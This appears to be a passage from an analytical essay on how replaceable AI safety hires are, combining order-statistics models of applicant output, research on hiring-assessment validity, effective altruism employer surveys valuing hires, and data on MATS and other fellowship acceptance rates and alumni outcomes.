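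The worked case, with outputs of $500,000 and $400,000, looks most like the exponential row with 100 applicants. A normal distribution could hardly produce it, because an expected gap of $100,000 between the top two of 100 applicants would require a standard deviation of about $278,000. If the best applicant produced $500,000, the average one would then do nearly $200,000 of harm a year. Todd's suggestion that the top candidate might have twice the impact of the next one requires a very heavy tail, with a shape parameter of about 2.

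Suppose an employer's applications rose from 50 to 1,000, a twentyfold increase like the one at MATS. The gap would fall by about a quarter under the normal distribution, stay the same under the exponential one, and grow to 2.7 times its size under a Fréchet distribution with a shape of 3. This assumes that the new applicants are as good on average as the old ones. If most of them lack the basic skills for the job, the number of serious candidates may hardly have changed.

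The second-best applicant may also have taken another job by the time the employer needs her. Under the exponential distribution, the distance from second to third is on average half the distance from first to second, so losing the second choice makes the average gap between the best applicant and the next one available 50% larger. A result in R-bloggers' *Maximal spacing around order statistics* implies roughly the same for large, normally distributed pools.

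### Many places and many applicants

People who want to work in AI safety usually apply for several jobs, so it also helps to treat the field as one large competition. Suppose N people compete for K equally important places, employers choose the best K, and those who miss out do nothing for safety. Someone who doesn't know how good she is can still work out how much she should expect to add if she gets a place.

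Let T(N) be the expected total output of the best K of N people. When she joins as the Nth applicant, the expected total rises by T(N) − T(N − 1). All of that increase comes from the cases in which she gets a place, which happen with probability K/N. Given that she succeeds, she therefore adds

[T(N) − T(N − 1)]/(K/N).

Under an exponential distribution with average output μ, the best person exceeds the second by μ on average, the second exceeds the third by μ/2, the third exceeds the fourth by μ/3, and so on. Adding up these steps, the i-th best person's expected output is

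μ[1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/N],

and the total for the best K is

T(N) = Kμ[1 + 1/(K + 1) + … + 1/N].

The Nth applicant contributes only the last term, Kμ/N. Dividing by K/N, the chance of getting a place, leaves μ. A successful applicant therefore adds, on average, what an average applicant would have produced, whether there are two applicants for each place or two hundred. This is because the first person to miss out, who would otherwise have filled the place, is also much better than average.

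Under a heavy-tailed distribution, if N is large compared with K, the output of each of the top K people grows in proportion to N^(1/α). So T(N) does too, and one more applicant raises it by about T(N)/(αN). Dividing by K/N gives

(1/α) × T(N)/K,

which is 1/α of the average successful applicant's output. This rises as the field becomes more crowded. With a shape of 3, eight times as many applicants for the same places doubles what a successful applicant adds. Getting a place in a larger crowd is stronger evidence that she is exceptional, and her lead over the first person to miss out grows as well.

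If candidates' ability is normally distributed, a successful applicant adds about 0.47 standard deviations when one person in ten gets a place and 0.34 when one in a hundred does. More competition for places reduces her contribution in this case, but slowly.

Successful candidates differ widely around these averages. With ten places and an exponential distribution, the best candidate exceeds the first person to miss out by 2.9μ, while the tenth-best exceeds that person by only 0.1μ. Someone with reason to think she only just got in should expect to add far less than the average.

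### How widely people differ at work

*Individual Differences in Output Variability as a Function of Job Complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) used studies of many kinds of work to estimate how much output varies between workers. Excluding sales jobs, the standard deviation was about 19% of average output in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones and 48% in the most complex ones. The last figure is close to the one in the table's normal row. If output in AI safety work followed that distribution and 100 people applied, the second-best would produce about 92% as much as the best.

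Research output seems to be more unequal. In *The Best and the Rest* (2012), Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis examined 198 samples covering more than 600,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They concluded that individual performance follows a heavy-tailed distribution rather than a normal one. They measured researchers' performance by the number of articles they published in leading journals.

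James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014) that this kind of measure can create a heavy tail by itself. Counting articles in top journals leaves out researchers who published none there, and people don't all have the same opportunity to publish. A scientist with a large laboratory and a famous supervisor will publish more than an equally able one without them. If the runner-up would have got the same laboratory and supervisor with the job, much of the difference in the two candidates' publication counts doesn't reflect how far apart they are.

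Comparing a successful applicant's later papers with a rejected applicant's would partly measure the benefit of the job, particularly in AI safety, where supervision is scarce. But counting papers may understate real differences, because one paper can change what the whole field works on while another attracts no readers. The evidence therefore supports a wider spread in research than in routine work, but it isn't enough to determine which row of the table to use.

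### How well employers can tell who is better

So far, employers have known exactly how good each applicant is. In practice they rely on interviews, tests and references, which predict performance imperfectly. Let r be the correlation between an employer's assessments and how well people would actually do the job, from 0 if the assessments are useless to 1 if they are perfect. If both are normally distributed, we should expect someone who scores z standard deviations above average to perform only rz above average. The expected difference in performance between the top two scorers is therefore

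r × (z₁ − z₂),

or r times the apparent gap. With 100 applicants and r = 0.4, this is 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.14 standard deviations. An employer who took the scores at face value would think the gap was two and a half times as large.

The chosen candidate may also be worse than the runner-up. Given their scores, each person's performance varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The difference between two people then has a standard deviation of √[2(1 − r²)], which is 1.30 when r is 0.4. With an expected lead of 0.14, the chosen candidate has only about a 54% chance of being the better of the two.

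The table shows the results for 100 applicants when the top two scores are the expected distance apart.

| Correlation (r) | Expected gap in performance, in standard deviations | Chance the chosen candidate is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 52% |
| 0.4 | 0.14 | 54% |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 58% |
| 1 | 0.36 | 100% |

These figures come close to supporting 80,000 Hours' remark that banks choose almost at random between their top candidates, even though the assessments are clearly useful. With r at 0.4, the person hired should be one standard deviation better than the average applicant, and the runner-up should be 0.86 standard deviations better.

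### What the hiring research finds

The choice of 0.4 comes from studies that compare job applicants' or employees' test scores with how well they do at work. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had overstated how accurate hiring methods are. Employers usually hire people with high scores, so the scores of those hired vary less than those of all applicants. This makes the correlation between scores and performance look too small, and researchers correct for it. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, whom employers had mostly chosen on other grounds. Their scores covered nearly the full range, so a large correction inflated the results.

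A follow-up paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), gives the revised estimates. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, had the highest average correlation, at 0.42. Job knowledge tests came next at 0.40. The average was 0.33 for work samples, in which candidates do part of the job, but only 0.19 for unstructured interviews and 0.07 for years of experience.

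Employers can do better by combining methods. The average across combinations of one to five common methods was 0.47, and a weighted combination of six reached 0.61. Results also vary widely within each method. For structured interviews, the middle 80% of values run from 0.18 to 0.66, which corresponds to an expected gap of 0.06 to 0.24 standard deviations when 100 people apply.

Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the revised ranking misleading because it corrects for a restricted range of scores in some methods but not others. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, reply that most of these objections are unrelated to their cautious approach to correction. The dispute hardly matters for replaceability, because even the highest of the older estimates,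 0.54 for work samples, implies only about a 56% chance that the candidate chosen from 100 applicants is better than the runner-up.

A newer meta-analysis of interviews is less encouraging. *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (Wingate, Bourdage and Steel, 2025) covered more than 30,000 people, and interviews explained only 9% of the variation in their performance, according to Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us* (2024). This corresponds to a correlation of 0.3, the square root of 0.09.

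All these figures may be too low. Most studies measure performance by managers' ratings, and *Selection tests work better than we think they do* argues that actual performance accounts for only a small part of the differences between ratings. If so, an assessment could predict good work quite well and still appear to fail because it doesn't predict who gets on with the manager. Suppose ratings correlate 0.7 with actual performance, and an assessment predicts ratings only because it predicts performance. If the assessment correlates 0.4 with ratings, it correlates 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 with performance, and the chosen candidate's chance of being better rises from 54% to 57%.

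### Assessing AI safety candidates

AI safety employers may know more about their applicants than these studies assume, because the MATS interviewees relied heavily on colleagues' recommendations and on having worked with applicants before. Months of working with someone should reveal more than an interview. But an employer has this information about only some applicants, and may hire someone it knows over a better candidate it has never met.

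Employers may also find safety research harder to judge than other work. *rohinmshah's Shortform*, discussing safety work at Google DeepMind, lists as one risk of hiring that someone's work may look good only because the employer is bad at evaluating it. A manager might be impressed by a researcher who produces many clear experiments on a question that turns out not to matter. Her assessment could then be a good predictor of the researcher's next performance review but a poor predictor of the research's value.

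We can roughly estimate the gap from the 48% spread in complex jobs. With 100 applicants and r at 0.4, the chosen candidate should produce about 1.48 times what the average applicant would, and the runner-up about 1.41 times. If the chosen candidate is expected to produce $500,000 of value a year, the runner-up would be expected to produce about $477,000. On the gap view, the hire adds about $23,000 instead of the $100,000 assumed in the worked case.

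A heavier-tailed distribution of output widens the gap between the top candidates, but poor assessment still shrinks it. Suppose the logarithm of output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so each standard deviation multiplies output by about 2.7. Someone at the threshold of the top 1% would produce about ten times as much as the median applicant. If an employer could measure output perfectly, the best of 100 applicants would typically produce about 43% more than the second-best. If its assessments correlate 0.4 with the logarithm of output, we should expect the top scorer to produce only about 15% more than the runner-up. If the chosen candidate's output is worth $500,000, the runner-up's would be worth about $433,000, or $67,000 less.

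One finalist would still produce at least twice as much as the other in about 60% of such cases, with the chosen candidate ahead in 34% and the runner-up ahead in 26%. Todd could therefore be right that finalists often differ by a factor of two, even though the person who gets the job should expect to add much less than that implies. For the chosen candidate's expected output to be twice the runner-up's in this example, each standard deviation would have to multiply output by more than 100.

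An organization might therefore gain more from assessing people better than from attracting more of them. Under the normal distribution, with r at 0.4, going from 100 to 1,000 applicants raises the expected quality of the person hired from 1.0 to 1.3 standard deviations above average. Keeping 100 applicants but raising r to 0.6 brings it to 1.5. Better assessment also makes the person hired less replaceable, because she is more likely to actually be better than the runner-up.

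No one has measured how performance is distributed among AI safety applicants, or how well employers in the field predict it. A proper study would have to compare the people hired with those rejected, even though the two groups then do different jobs with different support. An organization that hires several people in one round could more simply record how it ranked them and, two years later, ask reviewers who don't know the ranking to judge their work. If, over several rounds, the people ranked first do no better than those ranked fifth, the last person hired was probably not much better than the first person rejected.

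## What employers say a hire is worth

Nobody has measured how much the top candidates for AI safety jobs differ in performance, but employers in effective altruism have several times estimated in dollars what their hires are worth. 80,000 Hours collected these estimates partly to help people choose between working for such organizations and earning to give. Its *What skills are effective altruist organisations missing* (2017) reports an early round, in which 12 respondents said how large a donation would be worth as much to their organization as its latest hire. The average was $505,000 and the median $307,000.

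### The surveys of 2017 and 2018

80,000 Hours ran larger surveys in the summers of 2017 and 2018, mostly at a forum in Oakland for leaders of the effective altruism movement. It tried to include someone from every organization that had full-time staff and whose founders identified strongly with the movement. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community* (2017) covers 38 people. *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) covers 37, about two-thirds of those approached. Both samples included staff of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell and 80,000 Hours itself. Only a few respondents worked at AI organizations. In 2018 these included one each from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, AI Impacts and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

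In 2018, respondents had to think of a typical recent hire and say how much money they would need that day to be "indifferent about that person having to stop working for you or anyone" during the next three years. In 2017, they had to imagine that nobody could have hired the person until three years later, so the organization would have hired them later instead of losing them.

| Survey | Junior hire, median | Junior hire, average | Senior hire, median | Senior hire, average |
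|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $250,000 | $1.2 million | $1.0 million | $7.6 million |
| 2018 | $450,000 | $1.05 million | $3.0 million | $7.4 million |

The 2018 report gives slightly higher averages for 2017, $1.3 million and $8.2 million, but the same medians. Typical junior hires were research assistants, administrators and web developers, while the senior ones included chief executives and directors of research or operations. In 2018, a tenth of respondents valued a senior hire at $380,000 or less and another tenth at $20 million or more. Removing a single outlier cuts the 2017 senior average by more than half, to $3.6 million.

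The dollar amounts are high partly because these employers expected extra money to achieve rather little. In 2017, the median respondent thought that doubling the organization's funding for three years would let it do 28% more good. Suppose an organization with ten staff spends $1 million a year, and each extra dollar helps equally. Then an extra $3 million buys 28% more good, so the medians of $250,000 and $1 million correspond to about 2% and 9% of what the organization achieves. Losing one senior person out of ten could plausibly reduce its impact by that much. The average of $7.6 million would correspond to 71%, which makes sense only for a much larger organization.

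### What the question leaves out

Under the 2018 question, the hire couldn't work for anyone, which ruled out any other work she might have done, but the question didn't mention a replacement. Respondents who agreed about a hire could therefore give very different answers, depending on whether they assumed she would be replaced.

In the worked case, A produces $500,000 of value a year and B would produce $400,000. A respondent will ask for $1.5 million if they imagine A's post staying empty for three years, but only $300,000 if they imagine B taking over at once. If they imagine a six-month search, after which B does the job for two and a half years, they will ask for $500,000 plus something for the managers' time. Only the $300,000 answer measures the gap between A and B, and even that leaves out what A would have done otherwise.

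80,000 Hours pointed out that the figures are too low because an employer who considers only its own losses leaves out the vacancy chain. If A's employer replaces her with someone who would otherwise have worked for another group, that group loses them.

### Why employers who value their hires highly hire slowly

These organizations grew slowly and turned away applicants who seemed qualified. That is puzzling if losing a research assistant would cost an organization $450,000, because hiring another at an ordinary salary would then seem well worth the money. After a long debate, 80,000 Hours' *Recap* set out several possible explanations in 2019.

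One possible explanation for these figures is that the respondents were wrong, which 80,000 Hours considered quite likely. Most seemed to have spent only a couple of minutes on the question. An employee's absence is easier to picture than how the organization would adapt, what it would do with the money saved, or how her manager would use the freed time. Employers may also overrate their own work. But some errors could make the figures too low. Respondents might give lower figures because saying that a hire is worth millions implies that donations achieve little, which is awkward to tell donors. They might also forget that a junior employee could become a manager and let the organization hire more people later.

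Another explanation, which doesn't require anyone to be mistaken, is that each hire takes up managers' time. Suppose a hire takes a tenth of a manager's time, and that tenth is worth $100,000 a year. 80,000 Hours compares three candidates who would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year. Subtracting the value of the manager's time leaves $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate produces only 36% more than the next one but is worth five times as much to the organization. An employer could therefore value its last hire highly and still have no reason to take an applicant who would produce two-thirds as much. If managers' time became scarcer and the same tenth was worth $120,000, only the best candidate would be worth hiring. That resembles the situation MATS Research found in AI safety, where employers short of supervisors would consider only people who needed little supervision.

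The organizations may also have found it easy to raise money. If a charity can get another million dollars whenever it has a use for it, then a million dollars is poor compensation for losing a good employee. A high answer then reflects how little the charity values extra money, and is almost no evidence of the employee's value. Respondents could have considered passing the money on to a needier organization, but might not have thought of it. In 2018, respondents rated the shortage of talent at their organizations as 2.8 out of 4 and the shortage of funding as 1.5, which fits this explanation.

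80,000 Hours' last explanation is that keeping an employee is worth more than looking for one, because the employer has already found, trained and learned to trust her. Luke Muehlhauser reported that even after a demanding application process, Open Philanthropy in most cases couldn't tell which research analysts would fit until about two months into an in-person trial.

We can see how much this might matter by taking the 2018 median of $450,000 as the value of keeping a junior employee who has worked out well. Suppose a search costs $100,000 of senior staff time, a new recruit has a 60% chance of working out, and one who doesn't costs the organization $150,000 in training and disruption. In thousands of dollars, starting a search is then worth

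0.6 × 450 − 0.4 × 150 − 100 = 110,

about a quarter of the value of keeping the employee. If the senior staff could do $250,000 of good with the time the search would take, the result is −40 and they shouldn't search. Someone who already holds an offer is in a better position than someone who hasn't applied, because the employer has paid for the search. Her expected value is 270 − 60 = 210, still less than half of the survey figure.

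### Why not simply pay more?

An employer can value new hires highly and still be right not to raise salaries. In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked respondents how they might use money to attract more talent. One estimated that raising salaries by 50% might increase hiring by about 10%. Because existing staff would want the same raise, total costs would go up by about 30%. An organization that spends $1 million a year and hires two people would be paying $300,000 for an extra fifth of a hire, or $1.5 million for each additional person. Even if it valued junior hires at $450,000, the raise would not be worthwhile. The respondent also thought the raise might make existing staff 5 to 10% more productive and more likely to stay, which would make the real cost of an extra hire somewhat lower.

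Other respondents said that nobody else had the skills they needed, that their institutions limited pay, or that learning to trust and train people was the difficult part. Some did want to raise salaries, hire a recruiter or pay bounties for referrals.

The survey answers don't show whether A displaces anyone. If managers have time for only one new person, A may take a place that B would otherwise have filled. If B's work wouldn't be worth the time it takes to manage her, the post would stay empty without A. In both cases the employer values A highly and rejects B.

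### The case for dropping the question

In the EA Forum discussion of *Recap*, one critic argued that 80,000 Hours should drop the question. It had already taken a lot of effort to explain, and the critic couldn't see who would act differently because of the answers. Respondents also had no experience to draw on, since no employer ever has to choose between a payment and an employee's complete absence for three years. The critic suggested asking employers to place a hire on a scale, from someone easy to replace to someone who lets the organization do important new things, and also wanted to know how much organizations paid and how hard they had found it to raise money.

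Another reader pointed out that being unable to work "for you or anyone" for three years could damage the rest of a person's career. A respondent who took the wording literally might therefore have included much of her lifetime's impact. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and the same reader asked whether the survey, whose questions were all about losses, had allowed for this.

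80,000 Hours agreed that nobody should rely on the precise numbers when choosing a career, but still took them as evidence that the movement's leaders thought a recent hire could be worth more than a six-figure donation every year. It also drafted a new question, in which a genie offers an employer either a sum of money or a new applicant created from thin air. The applicant would be as far ahead of the next-best candidate as the employer's last hire had seemed when assessed. The employer could give the money to any organization and had to count the applicant's lifetime impact on the world.

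The draft question is closer to the equation for the value of a hire. Someone created from thin air gives up no other work, so oA is zero, and an employer who considers the whole world should include what B does after A displaces her. But a respondent would have only a few minutes to estimate B's prospects, the size of any displacement chain and the best use of the money. The critic recommended as strongly as possible against any question involving genies.

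### The 2024 survey

A later survey asked about the runner-up directly. Moss and Sleegers (2025), in *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, report the answers of 25 people who attended a forum near Santa Cruz. The forum was for 39 leaders of organizations and projects that build the effective altruism community (Solar, 2024, *Meta Coordination Forum 2024*). Moss and Sleegers ran the survey for Rethink Priorities, a research organization, together with the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours.

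Respondents imagined a typical hiring round at their own organization, once for a junior post and once for a senior one. They estimated how much compensation would just make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first, and how much would just make up for leaving the role empty. Finally, they estimated how much money the whole community would have to receive, for instance in a major funder's reserves, to benefit as much as it would from gaining a person with the same potential lifetime impact as a typical hire.

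| Average answer | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| First choice instead of second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Role filled instead of empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| Person of equal potential joins the community | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

Rethink Priorities emphasized averages because they are more useful for estimating the total value of many hires, but warned that an average can be far above the value of a typical hire. The largest answers to each question were usually 100 to 1,000 times the smallest. The median value of hiring a second-choice junior candidate instead of leaving the post empty was $95,000, about half the average of $189,667. Median answers for senior staff were four to five times those for juniors, which is probably a larger ratio than that between their salaries.

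### How much the runner-up would supply

Dividing the first row of the table by the second gives the share of a hire's value that the employer would lose by taking its second choice:

- 88,737/272,222 = 33% for junior posts;
- 455,278/1,450,000 = 31% for senior posts.

So the gap is about a third of the hire's value at both levels, and the runner-up would supply the other two-thirds. The 1/α rule predicts this gap for a Fréchet distribution with a shape of 3.

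Typical respondents saw a smaller difference. Rethink Priorities also compared each person's own answers. For the median respondent, filling a junior post was worth five times as much as getting the first choice instead of the second, and filling a senior post four times as much. The runner-up was therefore worth 80% as much as the first choice for junior posts and 75% as much for senior ones, close to the 80% in the worked case. The gap is probably bigger in the averages because they depend heavily on respondents who named large sums, who also seem to have seen larger differences between candidates.

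An earlier quotation of the results on the EA Forum listed the gap for junior posts as $50,737, and a commenter calculated from it that the first choice was about 23% more valuable than the second. The report's current figure is $88,737, which makes the first choice about 48% more valuable, close to the 46% for senior posts.

For junior hires, the difference between $272,222 and $88,737 is $183,485, but the report gives $189,667. This is probably because 19 people answered the question about the second choice and only 18 answered the one about the empty post, since the averages fit those numbers to the dollar. If so, the nineteenth person must have answered $200,000, and the other 18 put the gap between first and second choice at about $82,600 on average, a 44% advantage for the first choice. Those 18 answers alone would bring the average gap across 19 people to about $78,000, so the quoted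 figure of $50,737 looks like an error.

The percentages may still exaggerate how differently the two candidates would perform. An employer that leaves a post empty saves a salary and some management time, and a careful respondent would have subtracted both from the value of the hire. If they come to $150,000 for a junior, the first choice produces about $422,000 and the second about $333,000, or 79% as much. Adding these costs back doesn't change the gap in dollars, because the two candidates cost the same to employ.

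Moss and Sleegers seem to have assumed that respondents hadn't subtracted these costs. They noted that a junior hire costs roughly $95,000, so the second choice may often not be worth hiring. If they are right, many organizations that lost their first choice would leave the post empty, and a successful junior candidate would often displace nobody. If respondents had already subtracted the costs, the second choice is worth $95,000 more than they cost, and the successful candidate adds only the value she brings beyond the second choice. The question's wording fits the second interpretation better, but people who answered in a hurry may not have noticed the difference.

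### What a newcomer is worth to the community

The last row of the table concerns a different decision, how much to spend on bringing people into the field. Rethink Priorities reasons that a project that recruits one extra person of junior-hire quality a year would seem to justify a budget of about $2 million a year, and that even a 10% chance of doing so would justify $200,000. AGB had argued that a hire could be worth much more to the field than to her employer, because the runner-up does good elsewhere. The survey appears to show such a difference, since the average value of a junior joining the community is 23 times the average gap between an employer's first and second choices.

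Much of that difference comes from comparing a lifetime with a single job. Suppose a junior hire will have ten jobs in her career, each worth as much to the employer as the first. If she adds only the difference in value between her and the runner-up each time, her career is worth about $890,000. If she adds the full value of filling each job, it is worth about $2.7 million. The average answer of about $2 million falls between the two, which would suggest that respondents expect newcomers to add more than that difference, but this depends on the number of jobs. With five, even the full value comes to only $1.4 million. People also tend to become more valuable with experience, and the respondents may not have thought about displacement at all.

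### How far to trust the 2024 figures

The attendees had 30 minutes for the whole survey, which also covered funding, outreach and the movement's priorities. Some told Rethink Priorities that the questions were too difficult. In the comments on the report, one respondent said many people had found the survey very hard and rather rushed. Another was especially cautious about the estimates of what hires were worth, and suggested that groups work them out together or that respondents be asked for the same judgment in several ways to see whether their answers agreed.

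The respondents also had reasons to exaggerate. They all answered on behalf of organizations, and a high value flatters an organization and its staff by implying that nobody else could do their jobs nearly as well. High values may also encourage good people to apply. Someone who had worked on the survey replied that differently worded questions had produced high values over the years. This person guessed that if the values were misleading, the cause was more likely a wish to give a good impression than confusion about the questions.

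Exaggeration affects the dollar amounts more than the shares. If a respondent makes all her organization's work sound twice as valuable, she doubles both answers, and the runner-up still supplies two-thirds of the value. The share also stays the same if she asks for a lot of compensation because her organization has little use for more money. It is wrong only if she exaggerates one answer more than the other, for instance by overstating how much better her own choice was. She might do this unintentionally by taking the candidates' scores at face value. If assessments correlate 0.4 with performance, correcting for this would reduce the average gap between the two candidates to about $35,000 for juniors and $182,000 for seniors.

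We can also translate the share into a decision that employers do face. Suppose a hire would stay until a fixed date T months away, and the first choice can't start for t months. Waiting for her gives the employer T − t months of her work, while the second choice could start now and work for all T months. The employer is indifferent when

(T − t) × vA = T × vB, or vB/vA = 1 − t/T.

If T is 36 months and the runner-up is worth two-thirds as much as the first choice, t is 12 months. An employer who believed the averages should therefore be willing to leave a post empty for a year to get its first choice. If the runner-up is worth 80% as much, it should be willing to wait about seven months. Some employers might wait a year for a director of research, but that seems a long time to wait for an events organizer.

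Another problem with the dollar amounts is that compensation paid to an employer isn't the same as value to the world. If a dollar given to the organization does half as much good as a dollar given to the best alternative, a junior gap of $88,737 is worth only about $44,000 in donations to that alternative. However, respondents said their organizations could spend a median of $5 million more over the next year before the extra spending became less than half as cost-effective as their spending at the time. Compensation of a few hundred thousand dollars would therefore have been useful to most of them, and easy fundraising probably explains less of the 2024 figures than of the earlier ones.

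An employer's answer also leaves out the good the second choice would do elsewhere if she weren't hired. If she would be worth $183,485 in the junior post and does half as much good elsewhere, hiring the first choice adds about $180,000 of value to the world, twice the difference between the two candidates' value to the employer.

### The missing figures for AI safety

Most of the 2024 respondents ran community-building organizations, and the difference in value between a fundraiser and the runner-up may be a poor guide to the difference for a security engineer. Rethink Priorities sent a shorter survey to other kinds of organizations linked to effective altruism, but only seven people replied, and five answered the questions about hires. The values they gave for a hire were no lower than those given by the forum's attendees.

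The closest thing to a price for AI safety staff comes from a 2018 survey by 80,000 Hours. It asked how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add someone to the community who could get a technical safety research job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million and the average was $3.3 million. A tenth of respondents answered $350,000 or less, and a tenth answered $8.2 million or more. For someone who could get a strategy research job at OpenAI, DeepMind or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the median was $1.4 million.

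These answers concern a person who would otherwise not have been in the community, so they don't show how much better she would be than the runner-up for a particular job. They also depend on what respondents thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Some may have imagined it cutting other grants to reduce long-term risks that year, while others may have imagined it giving less to global health decades later. Someone who imagined the second, and thought that use of the money much less valuable, would have named a much larger sum for the same researcher. Most respondents also didn't hire AI safety researchers themselves.

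No AI safety employer seems to have published a comparable valuation since, and nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 questions in 2025 or 2026. Justen, Base and Li surveyed 19 AI safety experts in 2023 about the talent the field lacked, and 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) reports whom 38 leaders want to hire, but neither survey was designed to estimate what a hire is worth.

Dollar values might not be very informative at the largest employers. A company with billions of dollars in revenue could name a huge sum for a good safety researcher because money is the resource it needs least. It would be more useful for the company to say how many months it would leave her post empty rather than hire its second choice, or how many supervised junior places it would give up to keep her. Both answers would be in terms of things that are also scarce at a nonprofit, so they would be easier to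 compare between employers.

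## What happens to candidates who are turned away

The employer surveys estimated the monetary value of the runner-up's work in the job she didn't get, but didn't cover what she did instead. AGB, the EA Forum commenter who supplied the example of A and B, once assumed that B would find something almost as valuable to do. By about 2019, AGB thought it more than 50% likely that B would either be unemployed for a significant period or keep her ordinary job and donate much less than effective altruism organizations usually assumed.

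Suppose B has an even chance of finding work worth $380,000 a year and an even chance of keeping her day job and donating $10,000. What she does instead is then worth $195,000 on average, and A adds $500,000 − ($400,000 − $195,000) = $295,000, about halfway between the level 0 and level 1 estimates.

AGB came to the harsher conclusion that so many good people were already looking for junior posts that if B found one, she would probably take it from someone else in the same position. AGB therefore thought adding a person to the pool was worth only the difference between her and the marginal candidate already in it. AGB relied on private information about who was in the pool, which readers couldn't check.

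Peter Hurford, the recruiter AGB was answering, had similar experiences. Rethink Priorities was hiring as fast as it responsibly could but still had to reject many people he would have loved to work with. He worried that someone who narrowly misses one job may keep narrowly missing others, and that a long search discourages people. He wrote that people in the movement had first counted only the gap between a hire and the next-best candidate, had then counted the hire's full value, and were now finding that displaced applicants often didn't do as much good elsewhere. He suggested that the original analysis might be closer to the truth, and AGB agreed with his summary.

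This evidence comes from an earlier market, and mostly from nonprofits that worked on other problems. Another commenter suggested that organizations concerned with the far future had fewer skilled and dedicated people to choose from. Hurford wasn't sure, because he had also screened applicants for commitment to effective altruism.

### Acceptance rates and empty places

AI safety training has become much more competitive since then. According to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first held open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned MATS analysis of the summer 2026 round, reports that MATS made offers to 126 of 2,203 applicants (5.7%) and put another 63 on a waiting list.

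Many other research fellowships are even more selective, with acceptance rates below 3%, as Zurek reported in her 2026 review. Most people apply to several programmes, so the share of people who get no place is lower than the share of applications that are rejected. For example, if programmes with 2,000 places in total accepted 3% of applications, they would receive about 67,000 applications. If each person made ten, about 6,700 people would have applied, and 30% of them would get a place. Nobody has published the actual number of applications per person, so the share who get no place could be well above or below 70%.

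Yet Zurek also found that many fellowships leave places empty, even though thousands of applicants are rejected. A surplus of good candidates can't alone explain this, because programmes would then fill every place, and nor can a lack of interest, because there wouldn't be thousands to reject. Something else must be keeping applicants out of the empty places, and what it is affects how much good B does after a rejection.

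Most applicants may fall below the standard the programmes want, so that few qualify even though many apply. A then takes a place that would otherwise have stayed empty, and displaces nobody. Alternatively, programmes may set a reasonable standard but misjudge who meets it. Zurek points out that reviewers with thousands of applications can spend very little time on each. In that case B may be as good as A, and could fill an empty place at another programme if the people running it recognized her ability.

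Places can also stay empty because applicants have to match a particular research area. At MATS, each research stream ranks its own applicants, so a mentor on one topic may have room while a mentor on another turns good people away. Strong applicants may also hold several offers and decline all but one late in the process, leaving some programmes with places they could have given to B a month earlier.

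There is some evidence that applicants are misjudged. MATS (2026) compared people's applications with their mentors' later ratings and found that the application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. (Its summary gives the figure as "at most ~25%", which two of the cohorts exceed.) These percentages correspond to correlations of about 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51, in the same range as the ordinary hiring methods discussed earlier. A timed coding test did worse. It predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings.

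Only admitted candidates have ratings, and they are more alike than the whole pool, so these numbers may understate how well applications separate strong candidates from weak ones. But the runner-up is close to the people admitted, so many of the 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list would probably have done about as well as many of the 126 who got offers.

### Where the successful applicants go

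Zurek cites a MATS figure that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded an organization in the field. The 2024 *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, which Richards summarizes, reported a similar result from an earlier survey answered by 72 people, 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. The independent researchers had stayed in the field, but this isn't evidence that an employer had a job for them.

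Not everyone found full-time AI safety work quickly. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* followed scholars whom MATS had supported for several months beyond its main programme. About five months after that extra support ended, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work.

Clay looked beyond MATS in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, compiling 647 alumni profiles from nine fellowships. He estimated that about 80% were still working in AI safety. He described this figure as directional, since he produced it quickly using AI tools and his own judgment of which jobs counted. He also found only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who have left the field have less reason to do. About 11% had gone on to a second fellowship, taking another temporary place that someone else wanted. Among alumni of ERA, a research programme,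 the share was 20%.

We can learn little about B from these figures. A programme that admits one applicant in 20 picks people who are already likely to find work, then gives them training, contacts and a mentor who can recommend them. If 80% of the people it admits stay in the field, the share among those it narrowly rejects could be 70% or 20%. Clay left open how many fellows would have entered AI safety anyway, and said that several people who run fellowships badly want to know. The surveys also make the programmes look better than they are, because satisfied people are more likely to answer. MATS describes the respondents to its 2025 survey as heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni.

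The 80% may not last, either. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish fellowships in 2026. If 80% of them stayed, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people, while its whole workforce in 2025 was about 1,100 by the estimate given earlier. Even if the true workforce was twice as large, it would nearly double. Some fellows will return to a degree before looking for work, and others already have jobs in the field, so they won't all need new posts at once. But unless employers grow very quickly, a rejected applicant in 2027 will compete for jobs with many more former fellows.

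### The missing follow-up

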